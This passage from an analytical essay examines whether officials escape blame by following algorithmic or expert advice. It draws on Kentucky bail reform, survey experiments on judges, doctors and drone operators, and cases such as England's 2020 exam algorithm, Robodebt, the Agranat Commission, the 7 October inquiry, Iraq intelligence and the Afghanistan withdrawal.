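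Most judges did not treat the new policy as binding. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* (2018), the median Kentucky judge granted release without money bail to 37 per cent of low- and moderate-risk defendants. The share of these defendants who got out before trial rose by 4 percentage points, from 63 to 67 per cent. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation.

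The threshold model can explain how a recommendation could change so many decisions even though judges still rejected it most of the time. Suppose a judge expects 12 units of blame for releasing someone who offends, but only 1 for detaining someone harmless, because that mistake rarely comes to light. The judge will release a defendant only if release seems at least 12/13, or 92 per cent, likely to go well. If the recommendation cuts the blame for a bad release to 4, the threshold falls to 4/5, or 80 per cent. Many more people will qualify for release, but the judge will still detain anyone who seems more than 20 per cent likely to offend.

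Convenience could also explain part of the effect. Overriding the recommendation meant giving a reason, and a judge deciding in a few minutes might have preferred not to. This took only a few words on the phone, but even that may have been enough to discourage overrides in borderline cases.

Differences between judges provide some further evidence about cover. In the March 2024 draft, Albright found that the recommendation raised lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Most of this gap arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation, whatever the defendant's race. Kentucky's judges are elected, and Albright suggests that those in more racially mixed places may have expected less political protection from the recommendation. This fits the theory, but the relationship was no longer statistically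 reliable once she accounted for whether a county was rural, so some other difference between counties might explain it.

The effect also faded. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018), a study of more than a million Kentucky cases, found that judges gradually returned to their old habits. The Intercept (2020) reports that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law took effect, but that more than half of this gain had disappeared by the start of 2016. Lasting protection might have produced a lasting change, so perhaps judges found that the law protected them less than they had hoped. Stevenson also found that missed court dates and pretrial crime increased after the reform, which may have made judges more pessimistic about releasing people. Kentucky also replaced its scoring tool in July 2013, so judges in 2016 were receiving different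 scores.

Lower blame plausibly explains at least part of what Albright found, though she cannot fully separate its effect from those of legal duty or new beliefs about risk with her data. An elected legislature had endorsed the recommendation, and Albright identifies the legislature, not the scoring tool, as the body that could take the blame. A president who follows software that the president's own government bought and chose to use has no such outside body to blame, and may get less cover than the Kentucky judges did.

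## Do people blame officials less for following an algorithm?

Bail records show what judges decided, but not how people would have reacted if a decision had ended in disaster. Researchers have studied such reactions by describing disasters to members of the public, varying the advice given beforehand, and asking who was to blame.

### A judge frees a drunk driver

The most direct test comes from survey experiments that began in the United States in 2021. Participants read about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation, after which the driver killed a pedestrian in another drunk-driving accident. In one version the judge decided alone. In the others the judge had advice from an algorithm, a probation officer or both. The advice was either probation, which the judge followed, or jail, which the judge overrode. Each participant read one randomly chosen version and rated how much blame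 the judge deserved from 1 to 10.

In two samples of 923 and 1,842 people, analysed together, blame for the judge rose by 9 per cent of the scale, or about 0.8 points, when the judge had followed the algorithm, and by 6 per cent, or about 0.5 points, when the judge had overridden it. The researchers had expected people to blame the judge less for following the algorithm and more for overriding it, and legal scholars had warned that algorithms would shield judges from blame. The difference between the two increases was not statistically reliable, and whether the advice came from software, a person or both made no reliable difference either. Participants did blame an algorithm that had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result.

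A recommendation to release therefore did not protect this judge when the release went wrong, although the prospect of such protection may have influenced Kentucky's judges. If anything, releasing the driver was slightly riskier for the judge after either recommendation than without one. The effects were small and did not change how willing people were to vote for the judge. Part of the added risk could also come from the wording, because the version without advice differed from the others in other ways too.

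In March 2022 the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,423 people and only three versions, in which the judge decided alone, followed the algorithm or overrode it. Blame was again higher when the judge followed or overrode the algorithm than when the judge decided alone, but the differences were smaller than before and neither was statistically significant. The evidence that following an algorithm attracts extra blame is therefore weak. There is much stronger evidence against a large protective effect, since none of the three samples showed one.

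The second experiment also examined why the algorithm did not shield the judge from blame. One factor was participants' trust in experts. Compared with those who trusted experts least, those who trusted them most blamed the judge about 33 per cent more for overriding the algorithm and about 17 per cent less for following it, although the second difference was not statistically reliable. Only the most trusting participants, a minority, blamed the judge more for overriding the algorithm than for deciding alone. Many of the others seem to have thought that a judge was entitled to reject the advice.

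Another factor was abdication, the impression that the judge had let the algorithm do the judge's job. One participant wrote of judges that "they hold the office". Participants said whose evaluation the decision had reflected and whose it should have reflected. Those who read about a judge following the algorithm were more likely to say the judge should have relied more on personal judgement, and people who said this blamed the judge more.

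The researchers estimate that this view explains about 66 per cent of the extra blame for following the algorithm, but the extra blame in this sample was less than 3 per cent of the scale. The estimate could also be wrong if some other attitude affects both this view and blame. Participants already knew that a pedestrian had died when they said whose judgement should have counted, which may have influenced their answers. The researchers also found little evidence that people expect better decisions from a judge who has an algorithm.

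These results look very different from those of Bartling and Fischbacher's Zurich experiment, in which delegating greatly reduced the chooser's punishment. One reason may be that the experiments measured blame differently. Each receiver in Zurich could deduct at most 7 points in total, so deducting points from the delegate left fewer for the chooser. Participants in the American experiments rated each person or system separately, so they could give both the judge and the algorithm the maximum. Real political blame can work either way, since a government may dismiss only one person after a disaster, while an inquiry can criticise everyone involved.

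### When advice does protect

Doctors seem to get more protection than the judge did. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to act as potential jurors. Each read one of four scenarios in which an AI system recommended standard or nonstandard treatment, a doctor accepted or rejected it, and the chosen treatment harmed the patient.

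Doctors who accepted AI advice to give standard care faced less risk of liability than doctors who rejected it, according to Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability*. Doctors who rejected AI advice to give nonstandard care got no similar protection, even though they gave standard care.

A later replication, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, found the same pattern and explains it with what it calls the Follow Both Model. People judge a decision as more reasonable if the treatment was standard, and also if the AI had recommended it. The four scenarios combine these two considerations differently:

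| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Treatment was standard | AI recommended the treatment | How reasonable the decision looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Accepts | Yes | Yes | Most |
| Standard care | Rejects | No | No | Least |
| Nonstandard care | Accepts | No | Yes | In between |
| Nonstandard care | Rejects | Yes | No | In between |

When the AI recommends nonstandard care, a doctor who accepts the advice can point to the AI's recommendation, and one who rejects it can point to standard practice. Consistent with this, the replication found no significant difference between accepting and rejecting the advice. A doctor who wants to avoid blame would therefore follow advice to provide standard care, but would have no particular reason to follow advice to depart from it.

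An AI system gave advice in all four scenarios, so the experiment cannot show whether following the advice reduces blame or rejecting it increases blame. Research on radiologists suggests that rejecting it increases blame. AJMC (2026), a managed-care publication, reports that people see radiologists as more liable for missing a finding when the radiologists contradicted an AI system than when they had no AI. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a study in which mock jurors' views of a doctor's liability also varied with how AI fitted into the doctor's work.

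Advice can also protect people who behave selfishly. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, studied people who had received selfish or prosocial advice, from an AI system or a person, before deciding how to behave. Others punished selfish people who had received selfish advice more leniently than those who had received no advice, and punished those who had received prosocial advice more harshly. The theory of cover predicts this pattern.

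Advice protects these people but not the judge, perhaps because they make different kinds of decisions. Jurors assessing a doctor ask whether a competent professional could reasonably have done the same thing, and a recommendation from a respected system is some evidence that one could. Sentencing also involves deciding how much risk to the public is acceptable, and people may think that society has given this decision to the judge personally. If so, a president could get some protection for believing a system's forecast of an attack, but little for letting it decide that the risk justified a war. This explanation is only a guess, because none of these experiments compared the two kinds of decisions directly.

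### When the machine acts

People seem to escape blame more easily when a machine does more than advise them. Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, ran three survey experiments with a representative sample of Americans, varying how much of a military drone's operation a human or a machine controlled. Respondents blamed the drone's operator less for a mistake that killed civilians when the drone was more autonomous. They also had less interpersonal trust, although their trust in the system's reliability hardly changed.

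By contrast, the University of Houston thesis *Public Perception, Approval of and Blame Attribution in Using Military Drones* found that people tended to blame the human involved in accidental civilian deaths, whatever the level of automation. The two findings may be compatible, because people could blame the operator of a highly autonomous drone less than other operators but still more than the machine.

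People probably blame the operator less because the operator has less control. If a drone selects and attacks a target by itself, the operator may have had no chance to prevent the mistake. The judge could have rejected the algorithm's advice, and following it gave critics a new complaint, that the judge had relied on the algorithm too much.

Bartling and Fischbacher's measure of responsibility explains the drone result better than the judge result. If the machine chooses the target, the operator does little to raise the probability of that strike, so the operator's share of the responsibility is small. By the same reasoning, a judge who follows a recommendation should usually bear less responsibility, yet the American participants blamed the judge no less. They seem to have cared about the judge's duty as well as who made the release more probable.

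Experiments in which a person and a machine both act fit this explanation. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 participants, using examples from driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever party had broken a norm, about equally whether it was a human or a machine. In the third study, more blame for one party meant less for the other. This trade-off was missing in the judge's case, where the algorithm only gave advice.

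The blame that operators avoid could shift to the machine, its manufacturer, or the commander or politician who decided to use it. A president who approves an autonomous weapon is more like that commander than like the operator, so presidents may not be blamed less even when operators are.

In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka told 999 Americans about a commander who had to choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one for a counterinsurgency operation with a United Nations mandate. The five versions of the scenario differed in the risk that each drone would hit the wrong target and in what participants learned about responsibility for any civilian deaths. Participants then said which drone they preferred.

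Rosendorf and colleagues found no evidence that telling people military leaders would be held responsible for civilian deaths reduced opposition to the autonomous drone, though they had expected it to. Accuracy mattered much more, and support shifted quickly towards the autonomous drone when its risk of hitting the wrong target was even slightly lower. People may already assume that officers are responsible for what their weapons do, in which case telling them so would not change their minds. They may also care more about preventing deaths than about who is held responsible for them.

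The experiment measured which weapon people preferred before anyone had died, so it cannot show how much they would blame the commander afterwards. The insurgent target may also have affected the answers. *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, a later cross-national study, notes that experiments on these weapons have relied almost entirely on Americans and often involve "terrorist" targets, which may inflate approval.

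### Is software a better scapegoat than a person?

The American judge experiments found no reliable difference in blame between judges who followed software and judges who followed a human adviser. Leib and colleagues found that people considered selfish decision-makers more responsible when they had followed an AI system than when they had followed a person, but punished them equally.

Public bodies don't seem to benefit from blaming software for discrimination. In *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands about public services that had discriminated against citizens. People held public organisations no less responsible for discrimination by an algorithm than for discrimination by a human. They held organisations more responsible for algorithms developed in-house than for those developed externally.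 A government might therefore get some protection by buying its software from a contractor. Alon-Barkat and colleagues warn that this could weaken accountability.

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) found that people avoided punishment more easily by delegating a task to a machine than to another person. Participants had five minutes to solve ten visual logic puzzles. Each then chose whether another person's payment would depend on their own score or on that of an agent, which was another participant for some and an algorithm for others. The algorithm was programmed to perform as well as the people in the room, and participants saw how well the possible agents had done. They could then add to or reduce the payment of the person whose choice had affected them.

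When the agent did well, people who had delegated to it fared the same whether it was human or artificial. When it did badly, those who had delegated to a machine fared significantly better than those who had delegated to a human. Feier and colleagues had suggested that people may see a machine's failure as further outside the delegator's control than a human's.

That seems to contradict the Zurich experiment, where handing the decision to a computerised die protected choosers less than handing it to a person. But a Zurich chooser gained from the unfair split, so using the die could look like gambling with other people's money. The people who delegated puzzles risked someone else's payment without gaining anything from a bad result, and the algorithm had shown the same skill as the human agents. Software may be a better excuse for someone who honestly tried to get the best result than for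 someone who acted out of self-interest. If so, it would be a poor excuse for a leader accused of starting a war to win an election.

Some people refuse to treat a machine as something that can be blamed. *AI in the Sky* gave people a dilemma in which a missile strike on a terrorist compound could kill a child, but cancelling it could allow a terrorist attack. The decision-maker was an AI system, an autonomous drone or a human drone pilot. Only 72 per cent of participants were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI system, and only 51 per cent about the autonomous drone. More than 80 per cent of those who did judge the machines thought the machines should launch the missile, as they did for the human pilot, but they distributed blame differently for the machines than for the pilot.

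*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) found a similar division in three studies with 1,153 participants. People who thought it made sense to blame machines blamed them as much as they blamed humans, while people who thought it made no sense didn't blame them. Participants heavily blamed both the developers and the users of a harmful system, and adding a simple explanation of the system's decisions did not change this. But when the explanation revealed clear discrimination, such as a decision based on race or gender, participants blamed the developers and users more without blaming the machine more.

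People may blame software more when it is described as highly capable. *Terminator-style robots more likely to be blamed for civilian deaths* (2024) describes research led by the psychologist Rael Dawtry at the University of Essex, in which people held robots more responsible for identical deaths when the description made the robots sound more advanced. A government could therefore have a reason to exaggerate how independently its system works. The report does not cover whether people blamed the humans involved less.

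### Managers who could avoid explaining themselves

Those experiments measured how observers react, but officials act on the reactions they expect. *Managerial advice-taking*, by Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch, tested what managers do when following advice can spare them having to justify an error. The final sample was 143 managers from Germany, Austria and Switzerland, each responsible for a budget and at least one employee.

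Each manager received a sales forecast for walking aids from either a human marketing expert or an AI system, then made their own. Both sources gave the same forecast, which the researchers had deliberately made poor by using a method unsuited to rising sales. Managers could adjust it, but if their final forecast was wrong by more than 10 per cent, the company's board would question their competence and demand a written justification of at least 200 characters.

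For some managers there was a way out. If they left the recommendation unchanged, they would not have to write a justification, however wrong the forecast turned out to be. The average adjustments were:

| Adviser | No way out | No justification needed if the forecast was unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 5.05% | 2.76% |
| AI system | 5.18% | 5.99% |

When the adviser was human, giving managers a way to avoid explaining themselves cut their average adjustment to the forecast by nearly half. Larger adjustments produced better forecasts in this experiment, and managers who made them expected their forecasts to be better. The experiment comes close to showing strategic deference, because some managers appear to have avoided explaining themselves by keeping a forecast they could have improved.

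The AI system did not have this effect, even though the rules excused managers from writing a justification whether their adviser was the AI or a human. Aschauer and colleagues argue that managers expect their superiors to accept a human scapegoat more readily than software. Managers adjusted the AI's forecast less when they felt more comfortable interacting with it, which the researchers treat as a sign that managers saw it as socially competent. But because of the exemption, managers did not need to persuade any superior. They may have brought assumptions from their own workplaces into the experiment, or may have disliked relying on software when their competence was in question.

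We should treat the difference between the advisers cautiously. Only 23 managers with a human adviser and 33 with an AI adviser had a way out, so the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Having to write 200 characters is also a very mild threat. Some managers may only have wanted to avoid the typing, although this would not explain why the human and AI advisers had different effects.

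A German experiment on personnel decisions also found limited willingness to use algorithms to avoid blame. In *Blame the Machine?*, Maasland and Weißmüller (2022) asked 288 young professionals and graduate students whether they would let an algorithm decide whom to promote or dismiss. Participants tended to delegate dismissals more than promotions, which is consistent with wanting to avoid blame for bad news. But this depended heavily on whether they had tested the algorithm first and how much they trusted it, and their dislike of algorithms outweighed their wish to avoid blame.

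### Why officials may still expect protection

These results seem to conflict with the behavior of judges who act as if an algorithm protects them. This may be partly because Kentucky's recommendation came from an elected legislature, while the judge in the American experiments had only an algorithm's advice. People might forgive a judge more readily for following the legislature's policy than for following a computer program, but the experiments did not test this.

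Officials may also misjudge how others will react. Participants in the puzzle experiment were no more likely to delegate to a machine than to a human, even though the machine gave them better protection when things went wrong. The managers made little use of the chance to avoid blame that the AI adviser gave them. Both groups seem to have underestimated the protection a machine offered, while judges who relied on an algorithm for protection would have overestimated it. The experiments therefore show that people can misjudge this protection, but not that officials usually overestimate it.

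Doctors appear to expect blame whether they follow an AI or override it. In the interviews reported in *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a psychiatrist said that if a psychiatrist trusted the machine and the patient died by suicide, it would still be the psychiatrist's fault. Other doctors worried about the legal risk of departing from an AI recommendation. Both fears may be reasonable, since *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, warns that a doctor could be liable both for following wrong advice and for rejecting correct advice. An official who expects blame either way will still defer if the blame for overriding looks worse.

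The people whose blame officials fear may also judge differently from the average survey participant. The replication of the malpractice experiment included German physicians as well as American laypeople. The physicians were generally more lenient, and the AI's recommendation influenced them more. Following AI advice may therefore protect a doctor more before other doctors than before a jury. It could similarly give a minister more protection before an inquiry staffed by people who trust experts, since the most trusting participants in the judge experiments were the least forgiving of an override.

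The surveys also showed participants the whole case, whereas in real life somebody has to discover a mistake and turn it into a scandal. An ignored warning gives a journalist or political opponent a document to quote and a simple story to tell. Suppose people would give an official 12 units of blame for either mistake, but a wrong override has a 60 per cent chance of becoming a scandal and wrongly following advice has only a 30 per cent chance. The expected blame is then 7.2 units for a wrong override and 3.6 for wrongly following advice. By the threshold formula, the official would follow any advice that seemed more than one third likely to be right (3.6/10.8), even though a survey would find no difference in blame. These probabilities are invented, and none of the experiments measured how often each kind of mistake becomes a scandal.

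Superiors can also set rules that protect their staff from blame. The board in the forecasting experiment promised in advance not to demand a justification from managers who didn't change the forecast, and a ministry or an army could treat its staff the same way. Voters can't make a president such a promise, so an intelligence officer or general may have more to gain from following a system's recommendation than the president does, and may pass it up the chain without mentioning any doubts.

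## What happened when politicians blamed advisers or algorithms?

A leader deciding whether to follow a recommendation can look at what happened to earlier leaders who blamed advisers or algorithms. In two of the six cases below, politicians had adopted an algorithm. In three, leaders relied on military or intelligence assessments that proved wrong. In the last, a president overrode his generals.

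| Case | Did the leader follow the advice? | Whom or what the leader blamed | Who lost their posts first | What official inquiries found about politicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England's exam grades, 2020 | Used the algorithm, then dropped it | The algorithm | Two senior officials | No public inquiry |
| Australia's Robodebt, 2015–2019 | Ignored early legal warnings | Officials' advice | No minister while it ran | Former ministers at fault |
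| Yom Kippur War, 1973 | Yes, until the last morning | No one openly | Generals | Defence minister not at fault |
| Hamas attack, 2023 | Yes, by the prime minister's account | Security chiefs | Security chiefs | No state inquiry yet |
| Iraq war, 2003 | Yes, but overstated it | Faulty intelligence | No minister | Leaders claimed too much certainty |
| Afghanistan withdrawal, 2021 | No | The previous president's deal and Afghan leaders | No senior figure | Too little planning for the worst case |

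### Blaming the machine

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the British government cancelled exams. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, used an algorithm to set A-level grades, which decide university places. The algorithm relied mainly on teachers' rankings of their pupils and each school's past results. Almost 40 per cent of grades came out lower than teachers had proposed. Four days after the results, ministers abandoned the algorithm and awarded the teachers' grades instead.

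On 26 August 2020 Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pupils that their grades "were almost derailed by a mutant algorithm", according to ITV's *Boris Johnson sacks education mandarin and blames exam fiasco on ‘mutant algorithm’* (2020). Ofqual's head, Sally Collier, had resigned the day before. On the day of the speech the government announced that Jonathan Slater, the education department's top official, would leave early. The official reason was that Johnson saw "a need for fresh official leadership", as quoted in AOL's *Johnson sacks education mandarin and blames exam fiasco on ‘mutant algorithm’* (2020). Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, stayed in his job for another year.

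The algorithm had done much of what ministers asked, although "mutant" suggests that it had changed in a way nobody intended. In March Williamson had formally directed Ofqual to keep the spread of grades similar to that of earlier years, which was hard to do without lowering many of the teachers' grades. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, later told MPs that the regulator had first advised holding exams with social distancing, and that Williamson had cancelled them without consulting it further. In evidence reported in FE News' *Mutant Algorithm Exam Fiasco*, Taylor also called it a "fundamental mistake" to think that the public would ever accept the algorithm.

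It is hard to say how much Johnson's phrase helped him. The opposition Labour Party had already accused ministers of using the regulator as a "fall guy", according to PoliticsHome's *Boris Johnson claims A-Level and GCSE results crisis was caused by "a mutant algorithm"*. The people who left their posts were officials, and Collier left before Johnson blamed the algorithm. Ministers' main protection may have been the separate regulator between them and the grades.

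Australia's Robodebt scheme lasted much longer and did more harm. From July 2015 to November 2019, its algorithms wrongly calculated that hundreds of thousands of people owed the welfare system money, and the government recovered A$1.76 billion with little or no human oversight, the Otago Daily Times reports. The central error was that the software took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other six. The software would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight, including those without work, and calculate that the person had claimed too much.

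Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging income in this way might not be lawful. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, nevertheless took the proposal to cabinet in 2015, with papers indicating that no new law was needed. A Royal Commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, later examined the scheme. Politicians and public servants blamed each other at its hearings, according to The Canberra Times. Morrison said he had acted in good faith on his department's advice.

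The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, rejected this defence in 2023. A minister in the next government summarised her reasoning in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Holmes found that Morrison knew the proposal reversed the earlier legal position without explaining why, and that he allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not make the obvious inquiry. Morrison rejected the findings against him.

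Holmes also criticised three other former ministers and a former department head. She did not treat the software as an independent culprit. She found that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", a verdict Prime Minister Anthony Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* on the day it came out. Albanese, a political opponent of Morrison's, also condemned "those who sought to shift the blame", according to The New Daily (2023).

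These two cases fit the Dutch survey in which people held public bodies just as responsible for discrimination by an algorithm as for discrimination by a human. Ministers were found responsible, but only when somebody asked who had ordered the software and what they had told it to do. Morrison's coalition won the May 2019 election while Robodebt was still running, and Holmes reported more than a year after the coalition lost the next election.

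### An inquiry that accepted the excuse

Morrison's defence failed, but an Israeli inquiry had accepted a very similar one for a defence minister half a century earlier. On Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. More than 2,000 Israelis died in the war. Israel's Military Intelligence had relied on a theory, known as "the conception", that Egypt would not attack before it had the air power to strike Israel's main airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Its analysts therefore saw an unprecedented troop build-up as defensive on the Syrian side and an exercise on the Egyptian side. The day before the attack, they still rated the probability of war as "low", and even "lower than low".

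The government asked a commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court, to investigate. In its partial report of 1 April, the Agranat Commission (1974) recommended removing the head of Military Intelligence, Eli Zeira, his head of research, and the army's chief of staff, David Elazar. But it found that the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, "was not obliged to order additional or different precautionary measures" beyond those his generals had recommended.

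This is the clearest example of cover in the six cases, because an official inquiry into a disaster excused a minister on the grounds that he had followed expert advice. The commission had some grounds for treating Dayan more leniently than Holmes treated Morrison. Morrison had reason to know that earlier legal advice pointed the other way, while ministers in 1973 received only one evaluation of the intelligence, because Military Intelligence was the only body in the country that produced one. The commission also noted that nobody had ever made the defence minister a "super chief of staff" who was expected to direct the army's operations.

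Elazar had relied on the same intelligence, but this did not protect him. The commission held that the data he already had should have led him to recommend calling up some of the reserves a week before the war. It apparently expected a professional soldier to question intelligence that a minister could accept. Elazar resigned the next day and complained that the commission had judged him and Dayan by different criteria, according to the Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir’s Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974*.

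The news agency JTA reported at the time that many Israelis saw Elazar as a scapegoat. A reserve officer, Motti Ashkenazi, led protests outside the prime minister's office, and many people wrote to Prime Minister Golda Meir urging her to dismiss Dayan. The commission had judged only ministers' direct, personal responsibility. It had deliberately left open their parliamentary responsibility, the duty to answer for what their ministries did, which was what the protesters cared about.

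Meir resigned on 10 April, nine days after a report praised her, which brought down her whole government. She gave no reason for the timing. The State Archives suggest that a fierce party debate about Dayan may have prompted her to resign when she did, along with the justice minister's opinion that a minister is responsible for the failures of his ministry. Shimon Peres became defence minister when Yitzhak Rabin formed the next government in June, according to *The "Agranat Commission" Report* from Israel's Ministry of Defense.

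The commission accepted Dayan's excuse, but the public did not. Voters had re-elected Meir's government in December 1973 (Fischer and Tsoref 2024), but that was before the report. The contrast between the dismissed generals and the cleared minister seems to have made people angrier. An excuse that an inquiry accepts may still hurt a politician if someone more sympathetic takes the punishment.

Meir had also overridden advice. JTA reported that the commission praised her for ordering a full call-up of the reserves on the morning of the attack, although Dayan had recommended a partial one. She also rejected Elazar's proposal to strike first, and told ministers that Israel would have risked losing American aid. The commission did not fault her for this in its partial report. An override may be easier to defend if the reason for it lies outside the adviser's expertise, as American politics did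 here.

Dayan may simply have believed the intelligence, and nothing here shows that he followed it to protect himself. But the case is evidence that following advice can reduce official blame afterwards, and a later minister could have learned that from it.

### An excuse that lasted ten hours

Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu used much the same excuse 50 years later. On 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked southern Israel and killed more than 1,200 people. At 1 a.m. on 29 October, Netanyahu posted on X that nobody had ever warned him that Hamas intended war. He wrote that all the security officials, including the heads of military intelligence and of the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, had judged that Hamas was deterred. About ten hours later he apologised, writing "I was wrong", and the original post was gone, the Cyprus Mail (2023) reported.

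Benny Gantz, a member of Netanyahu's war cabinet, had told him to retract the post, and the opposition leader, Yair Lapid, had objected that it weakened the army during the fighting. The heads of the army and the Shin Bet had already admitted their failures, whereas Netanyahu had only promised to answer hard questions after the war. Public criticism focused much more on his timing and his refusal to take responsibility than on whether the post was true. A leader can therefore suffer for using an excuse even if it is correct, though no state inquiry has yet established whether this one was.

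The post failed within a day, but Netanyahu stayed in office for more than three years. All the security chiefs serving on 7 October have since resigned or been dismissed, according to Ynet's *השאלה המכרעת היא מי בודק* (2026). The article's title, "The decisive question is who investigates," quotes Netanyahu's view of the dispute that followed.

Under Israeli law, the government decides whether to create a state commission of inquiry, but the president of the Supreme Court chooses its members. Yonatan (2026) recounts in *Netanyahu promised answers after Oct. 7* that Netanyahu first said everyone would have to give answers, "including me", but only after the war. Three years on, he was the only senior figure in office on the day of the attack who had not endorsed a state commission. The former defence minister and the former heads of the army, military intelligence and the Shin Bet all had.

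Most Israelis wanted a state commission, according to polls reported by Michigan Public (2025), and opposition politicians accused Netanyahu of shifting blame onto the army and Shin Bet by using their own investigations. His coalition preferred to have politicians choose the inquiry's members. In July 2026 it advanced a bill for a six-member committee chosen this way, which the opposition boycotted (Ettinger, 2026, *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts*).

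Israelis voted on 27 October 2026, in their first general election since the attack. Netanyahu's bloc won 53 of the 120 seats and lost its majority, according to Associated Press' *Difficult negotiations lie ahead in Israel* (2026). It had held as many as 68 in the previous parliament, according to PBS News' *Netanyahu’s party claims Israeli election 'stolen' as results show him losing majority* (2026). On 25 November the new parliament voted 65 to 50, in a preliminary reading, for a bill to create a state commission. The bill must pass three more votes. The commission's five members would have to publish an interim report within a year of its creation, according to Al-Monitor's *Israeli lawmakers advance October 7 inquiry opposed by Netanyahu* (2026).

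On 4 December Netanyahu, who was still caretaker prime minister, offered for the first time to accept a state commission, as part of a deal for a unity government. i24NEWS's *Eisenkot aims to form government next week as Netanyahu offers state inquiry* (2026) reports that he wanted both sides to agree on the judge who would lead it as a condition. The party of his rival Gadi Eisenkot, who was trying to form a government, replied that the public offer did not match what Netanyahu's team had said in private.

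We can't tell how many voters left Netanyahu's bloc because of 7 October, since disputes over his judicial reforms and conscription had also divided the country. In the same message he offered to freeze the reforms and negotiate a new conscription law, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu offers further concessions in exchange for unity government agreement*. He had withdrawn his excuse, so public acceptance of it doesn't explain why he survived for three years. A parliamentary majority and the lack of an inquiry probably protected him far more.

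### More certainty than the intelligence allowed

Both Israeli prime ministers could say that their intelligence services had missed a threat, whereas before the Iraq war the British and American services reported one that did not exist. In his foreword to the British government's September 2002 dossier on Iraq's weapons, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons. After the invasion in March 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles. Blair defended himself, then and later, by saying that he had acted in good faith on intelligence that turned out to be wrong.

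Two official inquiries examined how Tony Blair had used the intelligence on Iraq's weapons. The first, led by Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, reported in July 2004. Butler found that the government had published judgements at the outer limits of what the intelligence could support, and that the dossier's wording could make the intelligence seem fuller and firmer than it was. But he found no deliberate distortion and did not single out anyone for blame. He recommended that John Scarlett still become head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, even though Scarlett had chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assessed the intelligence.

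Blair told parliament that he took full personal responsibility for how the government presented the intelligence, and no minister resigned over it. Earlier that year, the BBC's chairman and director-general had resigned after a separate inquiry criticised the BBC for a report that the government had exaggerated the dossier. Blair won the 2005 election, although his majority fell from 167 seats to 66.

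The second inquiry, under Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016, 13 years after the invasion and nine years after Blair had left office. Chilcot concluded that the government had based its policy on flawed intelligence that should have been challenged but was not. He found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the text of the dossier, but he found that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty. The intelligence had not established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still making the weapons, and the Joint Intelligence Committee should have made this clear to Blair.

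Blair could blame the intelligence services for being wrong about Iraq's weapons, but it was much harder to blame them for the confidence he had added. The same would apply to a president who tells the public that an attack is certain after an AI system puts the chance at 70 per cent. If no attack was coming, the president could blame the system for its forecast but not for the claim of certainty. A leader who expects to need cover therefore has a reason to publish the doubts along with the advice, although the need to win public support for a war is a reason to leave them out.

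Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary, resigned from Blair's cabinet just before the invasion and told parliament that Iraq probably had no weapons of mass destruction in the usual sense of the term. His speech also made it harder for Blair to defend himself by arguing that any responsible minister would have drawn the same conclusion from the intelligence.

In the United States, CIA director George Tenet resigned in mid-2004, citing personal reasons, and President George W. Bush won re-election later that year. In December 2005, Bush accepted that much of the intelligence had been wrong and said he was responsible for the decision to invade Iraq. Neither Blair nor Bush lost an election over the intelligence, although voters in both countries were also judging the economy, the opposition candidates and many other things.

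### Overriding the generals

President Joe Biden faced the opposite problem over Afghanistan, because his critics could point to military advice he had rejected. In April 2021 he announced that all American troops would leave. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August, while the withdrawal was under way. On 26 August a suicide bomber at the airport killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans.

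A few days after Kabul fell, an ABC interviewer asked Biden whether his military advisers had told him to keep 2,500 troops in Afghanistan. He replied that nobody had told him that, as far as he could recall, but he also called the advice "split". On 28 September General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, told a Senate committee that he had recommended keeping 2,500 troops there. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, said he had shared this view. Neither would describe his private conversations with the president, but Republican senators used the testimony to accuse Biden of ignoring his generals and misleading the public about it.

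This is an example of the blame for overriding advice, O in the threshold model. The president rejected a recommendation to stay, and disaster followed. His opponents did not have to prove that 2,500 troops would have held Kabul, because two generals were on record as having advised him to keep them there.

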